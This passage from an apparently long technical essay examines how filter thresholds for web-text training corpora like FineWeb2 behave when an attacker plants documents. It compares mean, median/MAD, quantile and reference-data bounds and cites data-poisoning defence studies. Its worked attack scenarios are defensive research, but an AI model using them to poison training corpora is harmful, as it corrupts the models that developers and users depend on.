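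The trimmed rule rejected far fewer good documents because it assumed a log-normal distribution. Under that assumption, 300 genuine documents of exactly 20,000 words are practically impossible, so the rule can treat them as planted, but it also discards them all if they are real court judgments.

Working close to the limit also takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples needed includes a term that grows with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so halving the distance quadruples that term.

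### Reference data that contain outliers

Experiments on conformal outlier detection provide evidence about quantile cut-offs. The method scores how unusual each record is in a reference set of supposedly normal records. It flags a new record if only a small share of the reference records, say 1%, score as high or higher. This is a range check whose upper bound is a quantile of the reference scores. If the reference set is clean, the probability of flagging a normal record is at most 1%, which corresponds to β.

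Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analysed what happens when the reference set contains n₁ outliers among n₀ normal records. They proved that

$$P(\text{false alarm})\le\beta-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\beta-F),$$

where F is the expected share of those outliers at or below the cut-off. If all of them lie above it, F is 0, and the right-hand side is almost exactly (β − ε)/(1 − ε). If all lie below it, F is 1 and the result is almost exactly β/(1 − ε). These are the two ends of the quantile guarantee.

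Ordinary outliers usually have high scores, so they raise the cut-off, which makes false alarms rarer but causes the method to miss more outliers. Bashari and colleagues confirmed this on three tables and six image collections. The following figures are averages over the image collections for a target false-alarm rate of 1%. "Blind trimming" removes as many of the highest scores as there are outliers, without checking whether they belong to outliers.

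| Outliers in the reference set | False alarms, no cleaning | False alarms, blind trimming | Outliers found without cleaning, relative to a clean reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 86% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 65% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 51% |

With 5% contamination, the method lost about half of its detections when the reference set was not cleaned. Blind trimming overcorrected because it also removed normal records with high scores. It would also overcorrect in the example slice. Removing the longest 3% of documents and then taking the 99th percentile of the rest equals a single quantile bound with β = 3.97%. If the attacker's documents are all short, this bound rejects 4.1% of the clean documents instead of the intended 1%.

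According to Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, trimming works only if the signal used for it separates bad records from good ones and, among the good ones, is unrelated to the score that determines the cut-off. Trimming by length before setting a length bound violates the second requirement, since it always removes the longest good documents. Trimming by a different signal, such as the source website, could satisfy it.

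The outliers in these experiments were not designed to defeat the method. Bashari and colleagues assume non-adversarial outliers when they say that contamination makes the method cautious. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) sets the same condition on its particle-physics result, and warns that adversarial or low-scoring contamination can push false alarms above the target. This increase is small as long as the contamination does not affect the scores. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) guarantees a rate of at most β/(1 − ε) under contamination, which is 1.03% instead of 1% when 3% of the records are planted. Masking is the greater danger. In the experiment with 3% outliers, false alarms fell only to 0.5% because some of the outliers had ordinary scores. An attacker who gave every planted record an extreme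 score could reduce false alarms to zero, and the bound would then let through everything below the planted values.

An engineer who knows roughly how much contamination to expect can also adjust β. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) sets the cut-off so that β(1 − ε) of all records lie beyond it, where ε is the estimated fraction of contaminated records. This keeps the false-alarm rate among good records below β. In tests with a target of 10%, the average false-alarm rate was 4.2%, and the method kept a median of 67% of the detections that a perfectly set cut-off would have made.

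Balachandran also proves that some loss is unavoidable without labels. Suppose 5% of the records are outliers that look exactly like the most extreme 10% of good records. Together these make up 14.5% of the data. The same data could arise without any outliers if good records had become more extreme, so a method with a 10% limit on false alarms can flag at most 10 of the 14.5 percentage points. It therefore finds at most 69% of the outliers. As with the court judgments, more data of the same kind would not help, but someone who looked at the records could tell the two situations apart.

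Bashari and colleagues tested how much such inspection helps. A person labeled the 50 records with the highest scores, and the program removed only the confirmed outliers. With 3% contamination and a target of 1%, this brought false alarms to 1.0% and recovered nearly all of the lost detections. An attacker could still plant too many records for 50 inspections to catch. In the example slice, inspecting the 50 longest documents would remove 50 of the 300 planted ones. The remaining 250 would make up 2.5% of the data, enough to control a bound at β = 1%.

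## The case for median-based rules

A bound at the 99th percentile depends on the longest 1% of the documents, and an attacker can easily fill that 1% with planted ones. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that a minority of bad values cannot ruin, offers another approach. A program measures the centre and spread in the middle of the data, where good records are most numerous, and calculates the bounds from them.

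### The median and the MAD

The best-known rule of this kind uses the median as the centre and the median absolute deviation (MAD) as the spread. To find the MAD, a program computes the distance of every value from the median and takes the median of those distances. The bounds are then

$$\text{median}\;\pm\;k\times 1.4826\times\text{MAD}.$$

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. An engineer can therefore keep the familiar k = 3 and, on clean, normally distributed data, get the same bounds as the mean-based rule.

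The five measurements from the first example have a median of 6.28. Their distances from it are 0.01, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 and 0, so the MAD is 0.03 and the scaled MAD is 0.044. With k = 2.5, the bounds are 6.17 and 6.39. If an attacker adds the value 63.1, the median becomes 6.295 and the MAD 0.035, which moves the bounds to 6.17 and 6.42. The planted value fails by a wide margin, whereas under the mean-based rule it stretched the bounds to −42 and 74 and passed. Similarly, the $4 million income among Rousseeuw's ten was only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, but it is about 24 scaled MADs above the median.

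Both measures were already known when Frank Hampel promoted them for their resistance to bad values. Carl Friedrich Gauss had described the MAD in 1816. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, called the median in some sense the "most robust" estimate of a centre, because it tolerates totally wrong values in up to half of the sample. He called the MAD the "median deviation" and described it as the median's precise counterpart for spread. He worried about accidents, such as copying errors and misplaced decimal points. He thought that 5–10% of wrong values was normal for a dataset, and cited a spot check of a clinic's medical data that found 8–12%. He also saw a growing danger in computers processing data that no competent statistician had looked at.

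A theory of accidental errors can still apply to attacks, because it makes no assumption about where the bad values come from. Rousseeuw says in his course that the majority of the observations should follow a model, and that the statistician does not model the process that generates the outliers. A guarantee that holds for every possible set of outliers also holds for the set an attacker would choose.

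Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, applied this reasoning to flagging individual values. They defined an outlier by its position relative to the model for the good observations, regardless of how it arose. Methods based on robust statistics and a rival approach called outward testing both reached the highest possible breakdown point, but the robust methods did better in the worst case. The method they proposed builds on a suggestion of Hampel's, and statisticians often call the median-and-MAD rule the Hampel identifier.

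### Tukey's fences

Many data analysts know a related rule from the boxplot, a chart popularised by the statistician John Tukey. It uses the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, which cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the values, and the interquartile range (IQR), which is the distance between them. The rule accepts values in the interval

$$[\,Q_1-1.5\,\text{IQR},\;\;Q_3+1.5\,\text{IQR}\,].$$

On a normal distribution, these fences lie 2.70 standard deviations from the centre and reject about 0.7% of clean values, compared with 0.27% for the three-MAD rule.

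The fences have a breakdown point of 25%, half that of the MAD rule. The third quartile is a quantile bound with β = 25%, so an attacker who holds a quarter of the records can place all of them above it and determine its value. *An Introduction to Robust Statistics* illustrates this with the seven values 14, 17, 22, 27, 31, 185 and 236. The five ordinary values span 17 units, but the two stray values are on the same side and make 185 the third quartile. The IQR is then 168 and the upper fence is 437, so both stray values pass. The IQR could tolerate twice as many outliers if they were spread evenly over both sides, but an attacker has no reason to do that.

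### How far the bounds still move

A bound below its breakdown point still moves, and for the median there is an exact formula for the worst case. If planted records make up a share ε and all lie on one side, they shift the median of normally distributed values by

$$\delta=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2-2\varepsilon}\right)$$

standard deviations, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rousseeuw adds that no other estimate of the centre has a smaller worst-case shift, provided that the estimate moves along when someone adds a constant to all the data. The MAD grows as well. Measured in clean standard deviations, its new value d solves

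$$\Phi(\delta+d)-\Phi(\delta-d)=\frac{1}{2-2\varepsilon}.$$

When all 300 planted documents in the slice of 10,000 are far longer than the rest, the median log length rises by δ = 0.039 and the scaled MAD rises from 1 to 1.037. The three-MAD bound then rises from about 8,100 words to about 9,400 (from 9 to 9.15 on the log scale). The same attack with documents of 163,000 words raised the bound to 34,000 words under the mean-based rule and to 10,300 under the trimmed rule.

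The next table shows what happens at larger planted shares.

| Planted share, all very long | Median plus three scaled MADs | Upper fence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,100 | 6,000 |
| 3% | 9,400 | 7,000 |
| 10% | 14,400 | 11,000 |
| 20% | 35,000 | 39,000 |
| 25% | 69,000 | attacker sets it |
| 40% | 6 million | attacker sets it |

At 40% contamination, the MAD rule has not broken down, because the attacker cannot raise its limit any further by making the planted documents longer. But that limit is six million words, which is too high to be useful. The 50% breakdown point therefore greatly overstates how much contamination the rule can withstand in practice, and for this metric 10% is already a concern. The mean-based rule is still worse at 10%, since it accepts a planted group of documents of any length.

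The attacker also doesn't need to lose any documents to the check to raise the limit. A planted document of 9,400 words raises the median and the MAD as much as one of 163,000 words, because each counts simply as a long document. All 300 planted documents can therefore be 9,400 words long and pass. With a planted share of 3%, the attacker can't raise the limit any further, and 9,400 words is only modestly more than the 8,100 that would have passed anyway.

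Planted documents of ordinary length have the opposite effect, because they make the data look less spread out. If all 300 have the median length of about 400 words, the scaled MAD shrinks to 0.964 and the upper bound falls to about 7,300 words. If each is 300 words long instead, the median also falls, and the bound drops slightly further, to about 7,000. Even then, the upper bound rejects only about 21 clean documents instead of 13. The fence falls from 6,000 to about 5,400 words if the planted documents' lengths are in the middle of the distribution.

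Hampel had a more general reservation about "hard" rejection rules like these, which treat a value as completely good up to some distance and completely bad beyond it. In simulations that followed a large study at Princeton, such rules estimated the centre about as well as the best alternatives when the errors lay far from the other data. They did considerably worse when the distribution had only somewhat more values in its flanks than a normal distribution. Attackers who know the rule would place their documents in the flanks, just inside the bound.

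### Precision and genuine minorities

Median-based rules use data less efficiently than mean-based ones. According to Rousseeuw, the MAD has an efficiency of 37% on normal data, so it needs about 2.7 times as many records as the standard deviation for the same precision. He also lists Qₙ, an alternative based on the distances between pairs of values, which has an efficiency of 82% and the same 50% breakdown point.

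Random error hardly matters for a large slice. With 10,000 clean documents, the three-MAD bound typically has a random error of about 4% of the word count, against 2% for the mean-based bound. With 100 documents, the error on the log scale is ten times as large, so the bound could easily come out at 5,600 or 11,700 words instead of 8,100. Random variation would then move the bound more than an attacker with 3% of the slice would. Slices this small are common. In FineWeb2, 642 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script have 100 documents or fewer.

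A more serious problem is that median-based rules can reject genuine records that form a minority of the data. If the 20,000-word court judgments from the earlier example made up 10% of an untouched slice, the three-MAD bound would lie at 14,400 words, as in the table, and the filter would reject every judgment. The mean-based rule would keep them. Rousseeuw similarly concedes that his ten incomes might all come from a single long-tailed distribution, in which case the largest is not an error, and that it would take a much bigger sample to decide.

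An engineer who expects such groups can compute separate bounds for each of them. This spares the judgments, but each slice is smaller, so an attacker needs fewer documents to reach a given share of it.

### Skewed metrics

The 1.4826 in the MAD rule and the 1.5 in Tukey's fences suit symmetric data, but many metrics, such as raw word counts, are skewed. In the clean part of the slice, the quartiles are about 206 and 792 words, which puts the upper fence at 1,670 words. Nearly 8% of the clean documents are longer than that, so the filter removes about 750 good documents even without an attack. The three-MAD rule does slightly worse. Its upper bound is about 1,480 words, and it removes almost 10% of the clean documents. Both lower bounds are negative, so they reject nothing.

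The simplest fix is to take logarithms first, as in the log-scale examples. If the counts are roughly log-normal, their logarithms are roughly symmetric, and the losses return to 0.7% for the fences and 0.27% for the MAD rule. But logarithms are undefined at zero, and they make a metric skewed towards low values even more skewed.

The adjusted boxplot deals with skewness directly. It relies on the medcouple (MC), a measure that considers every pair of values with one below and one above the median. For each pair, a program calculates how much further the upper value lies from the median than the lower one, and divides this by the distance between the two. The medcouple is the median of the results. It is zero for symmetric data and positive when the upper tail is longer, in which case the fences become

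$$[\,Q_1-1.5\,e^{-4\,\text{MC}}\,\text{IQR},\;\;Q_3+1.5\,e^{3\,\text{MC}}\,\text{IQR}\,].$$

For the raw word counts, the medcouple is about 0.40. The upper fence moves out to roughly 3,700 words and the lower one moves to about 26, so the check now has a working lower bound. Together they reject about 1.7% of the clean documents, which is much better than 8% but not as good as taking logarithms when the log-normal assumption holds. Rousseeuw shows a similar improvement on the lengths of hospital stays, where the standard fence flags many patients and the adjusted one flags only a few.

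The adjustment gives an attacker one more quantity to influence, the medcouple. Its breakdown point is 25%, the same as that of the quartiles, but it appears in an exponent. If planted documents raise it by 0.05, the distance from the third quartile to the upper fence grows by 16%, in addition to any change they cause in the quartiles.

### Tied values

The MAD fails differently when many records have exactly the same value. It can drop to zero, which statisticians call implosion. The accepted range then shrinks to a single value, so the check rejects nearly everything. In the opposite failure, explosion, the measure of spread grows towards infinity and the check accepts everything.

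Metrics for repetition are prone to implosion. A document without repeated lines scores zero on the share of duplicate lines, and that can be true of most documents in a slice. If 60% score zero, the median is zero, and so are more than half of the distances from it. The MAD and both bounds are then zero, and the filter rejects the other 40%, including a long article that repeats one short line. This happens without an attacker, and a larger k does not help because it multiplies a MAD of zero. Tukey's fences collapse on such a metric only when at least 75% of the documents score zero, because only then is the third quartile also zero.

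When just under half of the values are tied, an attacker can add enough matching records to push the share past half. In a slice where 48.5% of the clean documents score zero, a planted share of 3% brings the zeros to just over half, and the MAD drops to zero. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give an example with eleven numbers, five of which are 1.3, and a MAD of 0.2. Changing a single number from 1.0 to 1.3 reduces the MAD to zero, so the breakdown point for this sample is 1/11, although textbooks give the MAD's breakdown point as about one half. An attacker who can only add numbers needs two copies of 1.3 to get the same result.

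The five measurements are vulnerable too. Planting four copies of one of them, 6.25, makes five of the nine values equal, and the MAD rule then rejects the other four genuine measurements. The mean-based rule rejected only one of those four, even with ten planted copies.

Davies and Gather prove that ties limit every measure of spread that scales with the data and ignores shifts. If a share Δ of the values are identical, the breakdown point is at most about (1 − Δ)/2. They also describe a modified MAD that reaches this limit. The ordinary MAD is the distance that covers half of all values, while the modified MAD covers a share of (1 + Δ)/2, which is all the tied values plus half of the others. For the eleven numbers, this raises the breakdown point from 1/11 to 3/11. For a repetition metric on which 60% of the documents score zero, the modified MAD is the median of the non-zero scores, so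 the range no longer collapses. However, the factor 1.4826 is not justified for such data, and an engineer would have to choose k by testing how many good documents the filter rejects.

### FineWeb2's cut-off for language confidence

FineWeb2's threshold for language confidence combines a median with a standard deviation and two fixed limits. The scores, between 0 and 1, come from a classifier called GlotLID, and the pipeline removes documents that score below

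$$\max\{0.3,\;\min\{0.9,\;\text{median}-\sigma\}\},$$

where the median and the standard deviation σ come from all the scores for that language.

Earlier corpora used one confidence threshold for all languages, 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. Penedo and colleagues objected that confidence differs between languages for reasons unrelated to quality, since classifiers give lower scores to a language that has a close relative. They trained models on data filtered at increasingly high thresholds, each removing another 5% of the documents. The models did best with thresholds above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian and around 0.3 for Swahili. For most of the nine test languages, the formula gives a threshold in the best-performing range. This is evidence that the formula improves ordinary data, but the researchers did not test it against planted records.

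Planted documents barely move the median in this formula, but they can lower the threshold by raising σ. Suppose the clean documents in some language have a median confidence of 0.95, a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which gives a threshold of 0.87. An attacker plants 3% of the documents, each with a confidence of 0.1, perhaps by mixing many languages in one text. The standard deviation doubles to 0.16, and the threshold falls to about 0.79. If the attacker plants 10%, the threshold falls below 0.7. The planted documents still fail the check, but other documents that score between the old and new thresholds now pass. These are likely to be noisy or in a related language.

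The breakdown point does not show this weakness. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and no attacker can move the threshold arbitrarily far.

Replacing σ with a scaled MAD, which is harder to inflate, would make the threshold steadier. On normally distributed data, a planted share of 3% raises the scaled MAD by only about 4%. But confidence scores may bunch together near 1, and then the MAD would be close to zero, though the standard deviation is less likely to fall that low. A threshold based on the MAD would then be close to the median, and without the upper limit of 0.9, the filter could reject almost half of the documents.

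The lower limit of 0.3 on the threshold restricts masking, because a document that scores below 0.3 fails however many records an attacker plants. It also makes the threshold practically constant for Swahili. Almost 65% of the Swahili documents score below 0.3, so their median is also below 0.3 and the formula returns the lower limit. To raise the threshold, an attacker would first have to lift the median above 0.3, which requires planted records to make up at least 23% of the Swahili data.

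The upper limit of 0.9 restricts swamping, since documents with a higher score always pass, but it does little against masking. For a language with a median of 0.99, a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula gives a threshold of 0.94, which the limit reduces to 0.9. If an attacker plants documents with a confidence of 0.1, a share of about 0.7% is enough to bring the threshold below 0.9, and it keeps falling as the share grows. The range between the two limits is wide, and most thresholds in it are harmful for languages such as Arabic and Russian, which did best with thresholds above 0.8.

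Penedo and colleagues also tried the median in other filters in the pipeline, which set thresholds a certain number of standard deviations from the mean. The median variant produced similar values, so switching to the median has little downside on ordinary web data. The similarity does not extend to data with planted records, and a variant that keeps the standard deviation would still have that measure's weakness.

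### When most of the data are bad

All median-based rules depend on good records being in the majority. In some slices of the data they are not, even before an attacker adds any records. Penedo and colleagues report that when a small language is closely related to a larger one, its corpus can consist mostly of misclassified documents in the larger language, sometimes more than 90%. The median confidence then describes the wrong language, and a robust rule would limit the influence of the genuine documents instead of the misclassified ones.

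Milder contamination also reduces how much an attacker has to plant. If 40% of a slice is already junk with scores on one side of the good documents, a planted share of 17% on the same side is enough to make bad documents the majority. Tukey's fences reach their limit when a quarter of the documents are bad, so the same planted share is enough when only 10% of the slice is already junk.

For the small languages, Penedo and colleagues used word lists rather than looking for a better bound on confidence. They listed words that are common in one language and rare in others, and measured how many documents contained none of them. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents had no listed words. The pipeline removed such documents from these languages unless the web address pointed to the right language, for example through the language's name or a country's domain.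 A manual audit of three small languages showed that the share of correctly identified documents rose by almost 30% for some of them.

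## The case for bounds from data the attacker cannot reach

The argument for setting bounds from data an attacker cannot add to is that a bound's source matters more than its formula. Planted records can move a bound only if they are in the data used to set it. If that data contains none, even the observed maximum, the most fragile rule, stays where it was.

The following table illustrates how far this is true for the example slice. Every planted document has 163,000 words, and the reference data have the same length distribution as the clean documents.

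| Planted share | Mean plus three standard deviations, from the corpus | Median plus three scaled MADs, from the corpus | Either rule, from clean reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| 3% | 34,000 | 9,400 | 8,100 |
| 23% | 4.9 million | 52,000 | 8,100 |

When 3% of the records are planted, switching from the mean to the median removes most of the damage, and a cleaner data source adds little. But the median-based bound is more than six times too high when 23% are planted, and then only a different data source helps.

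### Limits that people set

A bound is most protected from an attacker when a person picks the number. DeepMind's rules for Gopher use bounds of this kind, and Penedo and colleagues kept several of them unchanged for every language in FineWeb2. A document must have between 50 and 100,000 words, at most one symbol for every ten words, and at most nine bullet points for every ten lines. Another rule requires at least two words from a list of the language's common words. The minimum of two is fixed, but the list comes from reference data.

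In the example slice, the length limits reject about 180 of the 9,700 clean documents, all of them short. The upper limit is high enough that all 300 planted documents could be 100,000 words long and still pass, whereas the median-based rule would reject anything above 9,400 words even after the attack.

People can set tighter limits if they work on one language at a time, as native speakers did when they chose the cut-offs for ROOTS, the corpus BigScience built for the language model BLOOM. About 38% of ROOTS came from the web collection OSCAR (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*). BigScience used OSCAR text only in the 13 languages for which it could find native speakers to choose the cut-offs.

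The native speakers' cut-offs removed 5% of the documents in Basque, 17% in English and 49% in Bengali, averaging about 20% across the 13 languages. CulturaX's percentile rule removed 34% in Bengali and 38% overall. The two projects started from different crawls, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A percentile rule removes a similar share of every language, while a native speaker can decide that half of one language's pages are junk and nearly all of another's are fine. The differences between languages may also reflect how strict each speaker was.

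An attacker can still influence the cut-offs that native speakers choose, because the speakers look at samples of the corpus when choosing them. If 3% of the documents are planted, a sample of 3,000 contains about 90 planted documents. The speakers may recognise these as junk, or may mistake them for normal pages and loosen a cut-off to keep them.

The metric can also depend on outside data when the bound does not. Laurençon and colleagues trained a small language model for each language on the openings of Wikipedia articles to measure perplexity. They had the native speakers set a lenient cut-off so that the corpus would not become too much like Wikipedia. Someone who changed enough of a model's training text could lower the perplexity scores of bad documents without changing the cut-off.

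### True centres and poisoned centres

An early controlled comparison of protected and unprotected sources comes from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. They studied classifiers that sort examples into two classes. Before training, a filter removes every example that lies too far from the centre of its class, where the centre is the mean of the class's examples. The filter applies two range checks:

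$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le r_y \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\langle x-\mu_y,\;\mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle|\le s_y.$$

Here x is the list of numbers that describes an example, μ_y is the centre of its own class and μ_−y is the centre of the other. The "sphere" check on the left limits the example's distance from its own class's centre in any direction. The "slab" check on the right limits only its position along the line between the two centres. Examples that pass both checks are used to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary.

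Steinhardt and colleagues ran the filter in two versions. In one, it used the true centres, which no real defender would know. In the other, it calculated them from all the data, including the planted examples. The permitted distances r and s stayed fixed, so an attacker could only influence the point from which the filter measured. The attacker knew the data and the method, and could add up to 30% as many examples as there were clean ones. (Divided by all records, this is a planted share of 23%.)

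They tested the filter on two image collections. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The table shows the share of test images that the trained classifier got wrong.

| Dataset | No attack | 30% planted, true centres | 30% planted, centres from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

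The attack on MNIST-1-7 made the classifier nearly useless, since tossing a coin would give an error of about 50%. When the filter used the true centres, the attacker's best option was to put most of the planted examples at one spot on the edge of the accepted region. When it used calculated centres, the planted examples pulled their class's mean towards themselves, which rotated the line between the two centres and the slab with it. The filter then accepted planted examples far outside the original region, even beyond the centre of the other class.

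Testing a filter against known attacks leaves open whether a cleverer one exists, so Steinhardt and colleagues also calculated certificates, which are upper limits on the damage from any attack. Training penalises errors with a loss that is never negative. The loss on the clean examples therefore cannot exceed the loss on the clean and planted examples together, and planted examples count only if they lie in the accepted region F. For n clean examples and a ratio ε_c of planted to clean ones, this gives a limit for every possible model θ:

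$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\varepsilon_c\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The first term is the average loss on clean data. The second is the loss from the planted examples if every one sits at the worst spot the filter allows. A program searches for the model with the smallest U, and that value is the certificate. The certificate holds approximately if the dataset is large enough for training loss to predict test loss and the filter does not remove clean examples the model needs.

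With true centres and 30% planted data, the certificates bounded the error at 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. When the centres are calculated from the data, the accepted region depends on the planted examples, so the program has to search for the worst arrangement of them, partly at random. The certificates for both datasets were still good when the number of planted examples was at most 5% of the number of clean ones. The worst-case training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, which means an error of at most 12%, because each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1.

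The experiment is therefore consistent with the word-count table. A poisoned source did limited harm at small planted shares and great harm at large ones. But both versions of the filter used means, which have the lowest possible breakdown point. Because the experiment varied the source and not the formula, it does not show how well centres based on medians would have withstood the attack. Steinhardt and colleagues concluded that filters need to be robust to attack. An engineer could achieve this with a better source or a better formula.

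The true centres gave little protection on the IMDB dataset, which has 25,000 reviews, each described by which of 89,527 words it contains. Adding 750 planted reviews, equal to 3% of the clean reviews, raised the test error from 12% to 23%, although every planted review had passed the filter with the true centres. Most of those words are only weakly related to whether a review is positive, and the centres of the two classes are close together, so the attacker had a wide choice of harmful reviews that the filter would accept. A collection of spam and ordinary e-mails from the company Enron was also much easier to attack than the images, which is discouraging for text corpora.

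### A small clean dataset for a stream of examples

Nobody knows the true centres in practice, but a developer may have a small dataset collected before any attack began. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied filters built on such a dataset. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time and the model changes a little after each. The attacker in their study knows the filter exactly but cannot alter the clean initial data.

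They compared the sphere and slab checks with a simpler filter that limits only the size (the norm) of an example's list of numbers. The attacker can't control any of the three, yet they performed very differently.

The reason is the shape of the accepted region. Suppose the filter accepts small examples that point in the direction an attacker wants to push the model. Wang and colleagues proved that the attacker can then bring the model within a distance ε of the target (ε here is not the planted share) with a number of examples that grows only with log(1/ε). Getting ten times closer takes the same number of extra examples each time. A limit on size always accepts small examples, so it always permits this attack. If the slab check's bounds are tight enough and the target lies in a direction unfavourable to the attacker, the check excludes every useful example, and no number of planted examples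 can bring the model to the target.

Experiments on four datasets broadly confirmed the theory. The attacker planted between 80 and 200 examples and could see the whole stream in advance. The slab check withstood the attack even when its bounds were loose enough to keep 70–80% of the clean examples.

In a more realistic test, the attacker supplied a tenth of the stream at random positions without knowing what would come next. The slab check again did best. The sphere check did better than the size limit on three datasets, but not on the IMDB reviews. For most combinations of filter and dataset, error was lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the examples. Tighter bounds discarded too much data the model needed, and looser ones let the attack through, so an engineer who has protected the source of a bound still has to choose how many good records to discard.

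The damage an attacker did also depended on the difficulty of the task. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial cases. Both have only a size limit and one planted example for every ten clean ones. If each example is a single number whose sign gives its class, the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. If there are 10,000 features and each clean example gives information about only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

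These results may overstate how well clean initial data would work in real projects. Wang and colleagues split each dataset into initial, training and test parts, so the initial data was bound to resemble the stream. A project that uses a separate reference, such as Wikipedia, can't be sure of that resemblance.

### FineWeb2's comparison of sources and rules

The broadest test of different sources on web text is the one behind FineWeb2. Penedo and colleagues began with the thresholds of the English FineWeb pipeline and looked for an automatic way to adapt them to other languages. They compared five methods:

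- English keeps the English threshold unchanged.
- MeanStd measures how many standard deviations the English threshold lies from the English mean, and uses the same number of standard deviations in the other language.
- Quantile removes the same share of the other language's data as the English threshold removes in English.
- 10Tail removes exactly 10% of the reference data, as in CulturaX.
- MedianRatio multiplies the English threshold by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

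An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose average word length is normally distributed across documents, with a mean of 5 characters and a standard deviation of 2 in English, and a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3 in another language. The English upper limit is 10 characters, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For the other language, MeanStd gives a limit of 14.5 characters, MedianRatio gives 14, and 10Tail gives 10.8. Quantile also gives 14.5 because both distributions are normal, but its limit would differ from MeanStd's if one were skewed.

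The pipeline could take the statistics for these methods from Wikipedia, from the GlotLID-Corpus (the text used to train its language classifier) or from the Common Crawl data it was going to filter. The main comparison included only Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

The test covered Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each language, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.46 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of differently filtered text, then ranked them by benchmark score. They did this separately for three groups of filters. The FineWeb quality filters check punctuation and line length, the Gopher quality filters check word length and non-alphabetic words, and the Gopher repetition filters check for repeated lines and phrases. Testing 23 combinations in nine languages took 207 models. The table gives each combination's average rank, where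 lower is better.

| Source and method | FineWeb quality | Gopher quality | Gopher repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 7.00 | 6.33 | 6.22 |
| English | – | – | 4.22 |
| Common Crawl, 10Tail | – | 5.22 | 3.33 |
| Common Crawl, MeanStd | 5.22 | – | 2.22 |
| Common Crawl, MedianRatio | 4.00 | 3.89 | – |
| Common Crawl, Quantile | 4.33 | 4.56 | 4.11 |
| Wikipedia, 10Tail | 3.00 | 4.44 | – |
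| Wikipedia, MeanStd | 5.00 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Wikipedia, MedianRatio | 3.89 | 4.22 | – |
| Wikipedia, Quantile | 3.56 | 3.22 | 4.00 |

A dash marks a combination that Penedo and colleagues dropped because one of its filters would have removed either nothing or more than 75% of the data in some language. The unchanged English thresholds failed this test in two of the three groups, which is good evidence that hand-set thresholds do not carry over from one language to another.

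FineWeb2 uses the best combination in each column, which is why its bounds come partly from Wikipedia and partly from Common Crawl.

Eight pairs in the table differ only in the source. Wikipedia did better in six of them, but the average advantage was less than 0.2 of a rank. The choice of method often made a bigger difference. With Wikipedia as the source, for instance, the FineWeb quality filters ranked anywhere from 3.00 to 5.00. For the quality of a model trained on ordinary data, then, the formula mattered at least as much as the source. (Ranks also hide how large the differences in score were.)

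The benchmarks tested general skills such as reading comprehension, not resistance to attack. The choice of MeanStd on Common Crawl for the repetition filters shows how the two aims can conflict, because anyone with a website can add to Common Crawl and a single record can break the MeanStd formula. Suppose the clean documents in some language average 5% duplicate lines, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the bound is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 30%. If an attacker plants 3% of the documents and fills them with repeated lines, the bound rises to 55%.

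Taking the repetition bounds from Wikipedia by the same method would prevent this particular attack. Judging by the table, it would worsen the average rank from 2.22 to 3.89, still much better than the 6.22 without filtering, and would remove 25% of the text instead of 26%. A developer worried about planted records might well accept the worse rank.

### When the reference data do not fit

The main practical objection to outside sources is that they may differ from the text being checked. The bounds can then be too loose, like the ROOTS cut-offs that had almost no effect on the data behind CulturaX, or far too strict. The 10Tail method sets each filter to remove 10% of Wikipedia, so the two filters it adjusts in the FineWeb quality group can together remove at most 20% of Wikipedia. On web text, the group removed an average of 40%. Much of that was presumably junk, since the models improved,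 and a fixed limit on duplicate lines may have removed some of it. But the filters would also remove good pages that don't resemble encyclopedia articles.

Document length is an example of how large the mismatch can be. The 90th percentile is about 850 words under the log-normal curve for Serrano, Flammini and Menczer's sample of English Wikipedia, but 1,450 words in the example slice. An upper bound of 850 words would reject 23% of the slice's clean documents instead of 10%, or about 1,250 more documents. If the bound were instead a quantile computed from the slice itself, an attacker with a planted share of 3% could make it reject only 30 more clean documents.

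Reference data also go out of date. If the pages in the slice became 20% longer, a bound that used to reject 10% of them would reject 13.6%. An engineer can correct this by updating the reference data, as long as the new version is as trustworthy as the old one.

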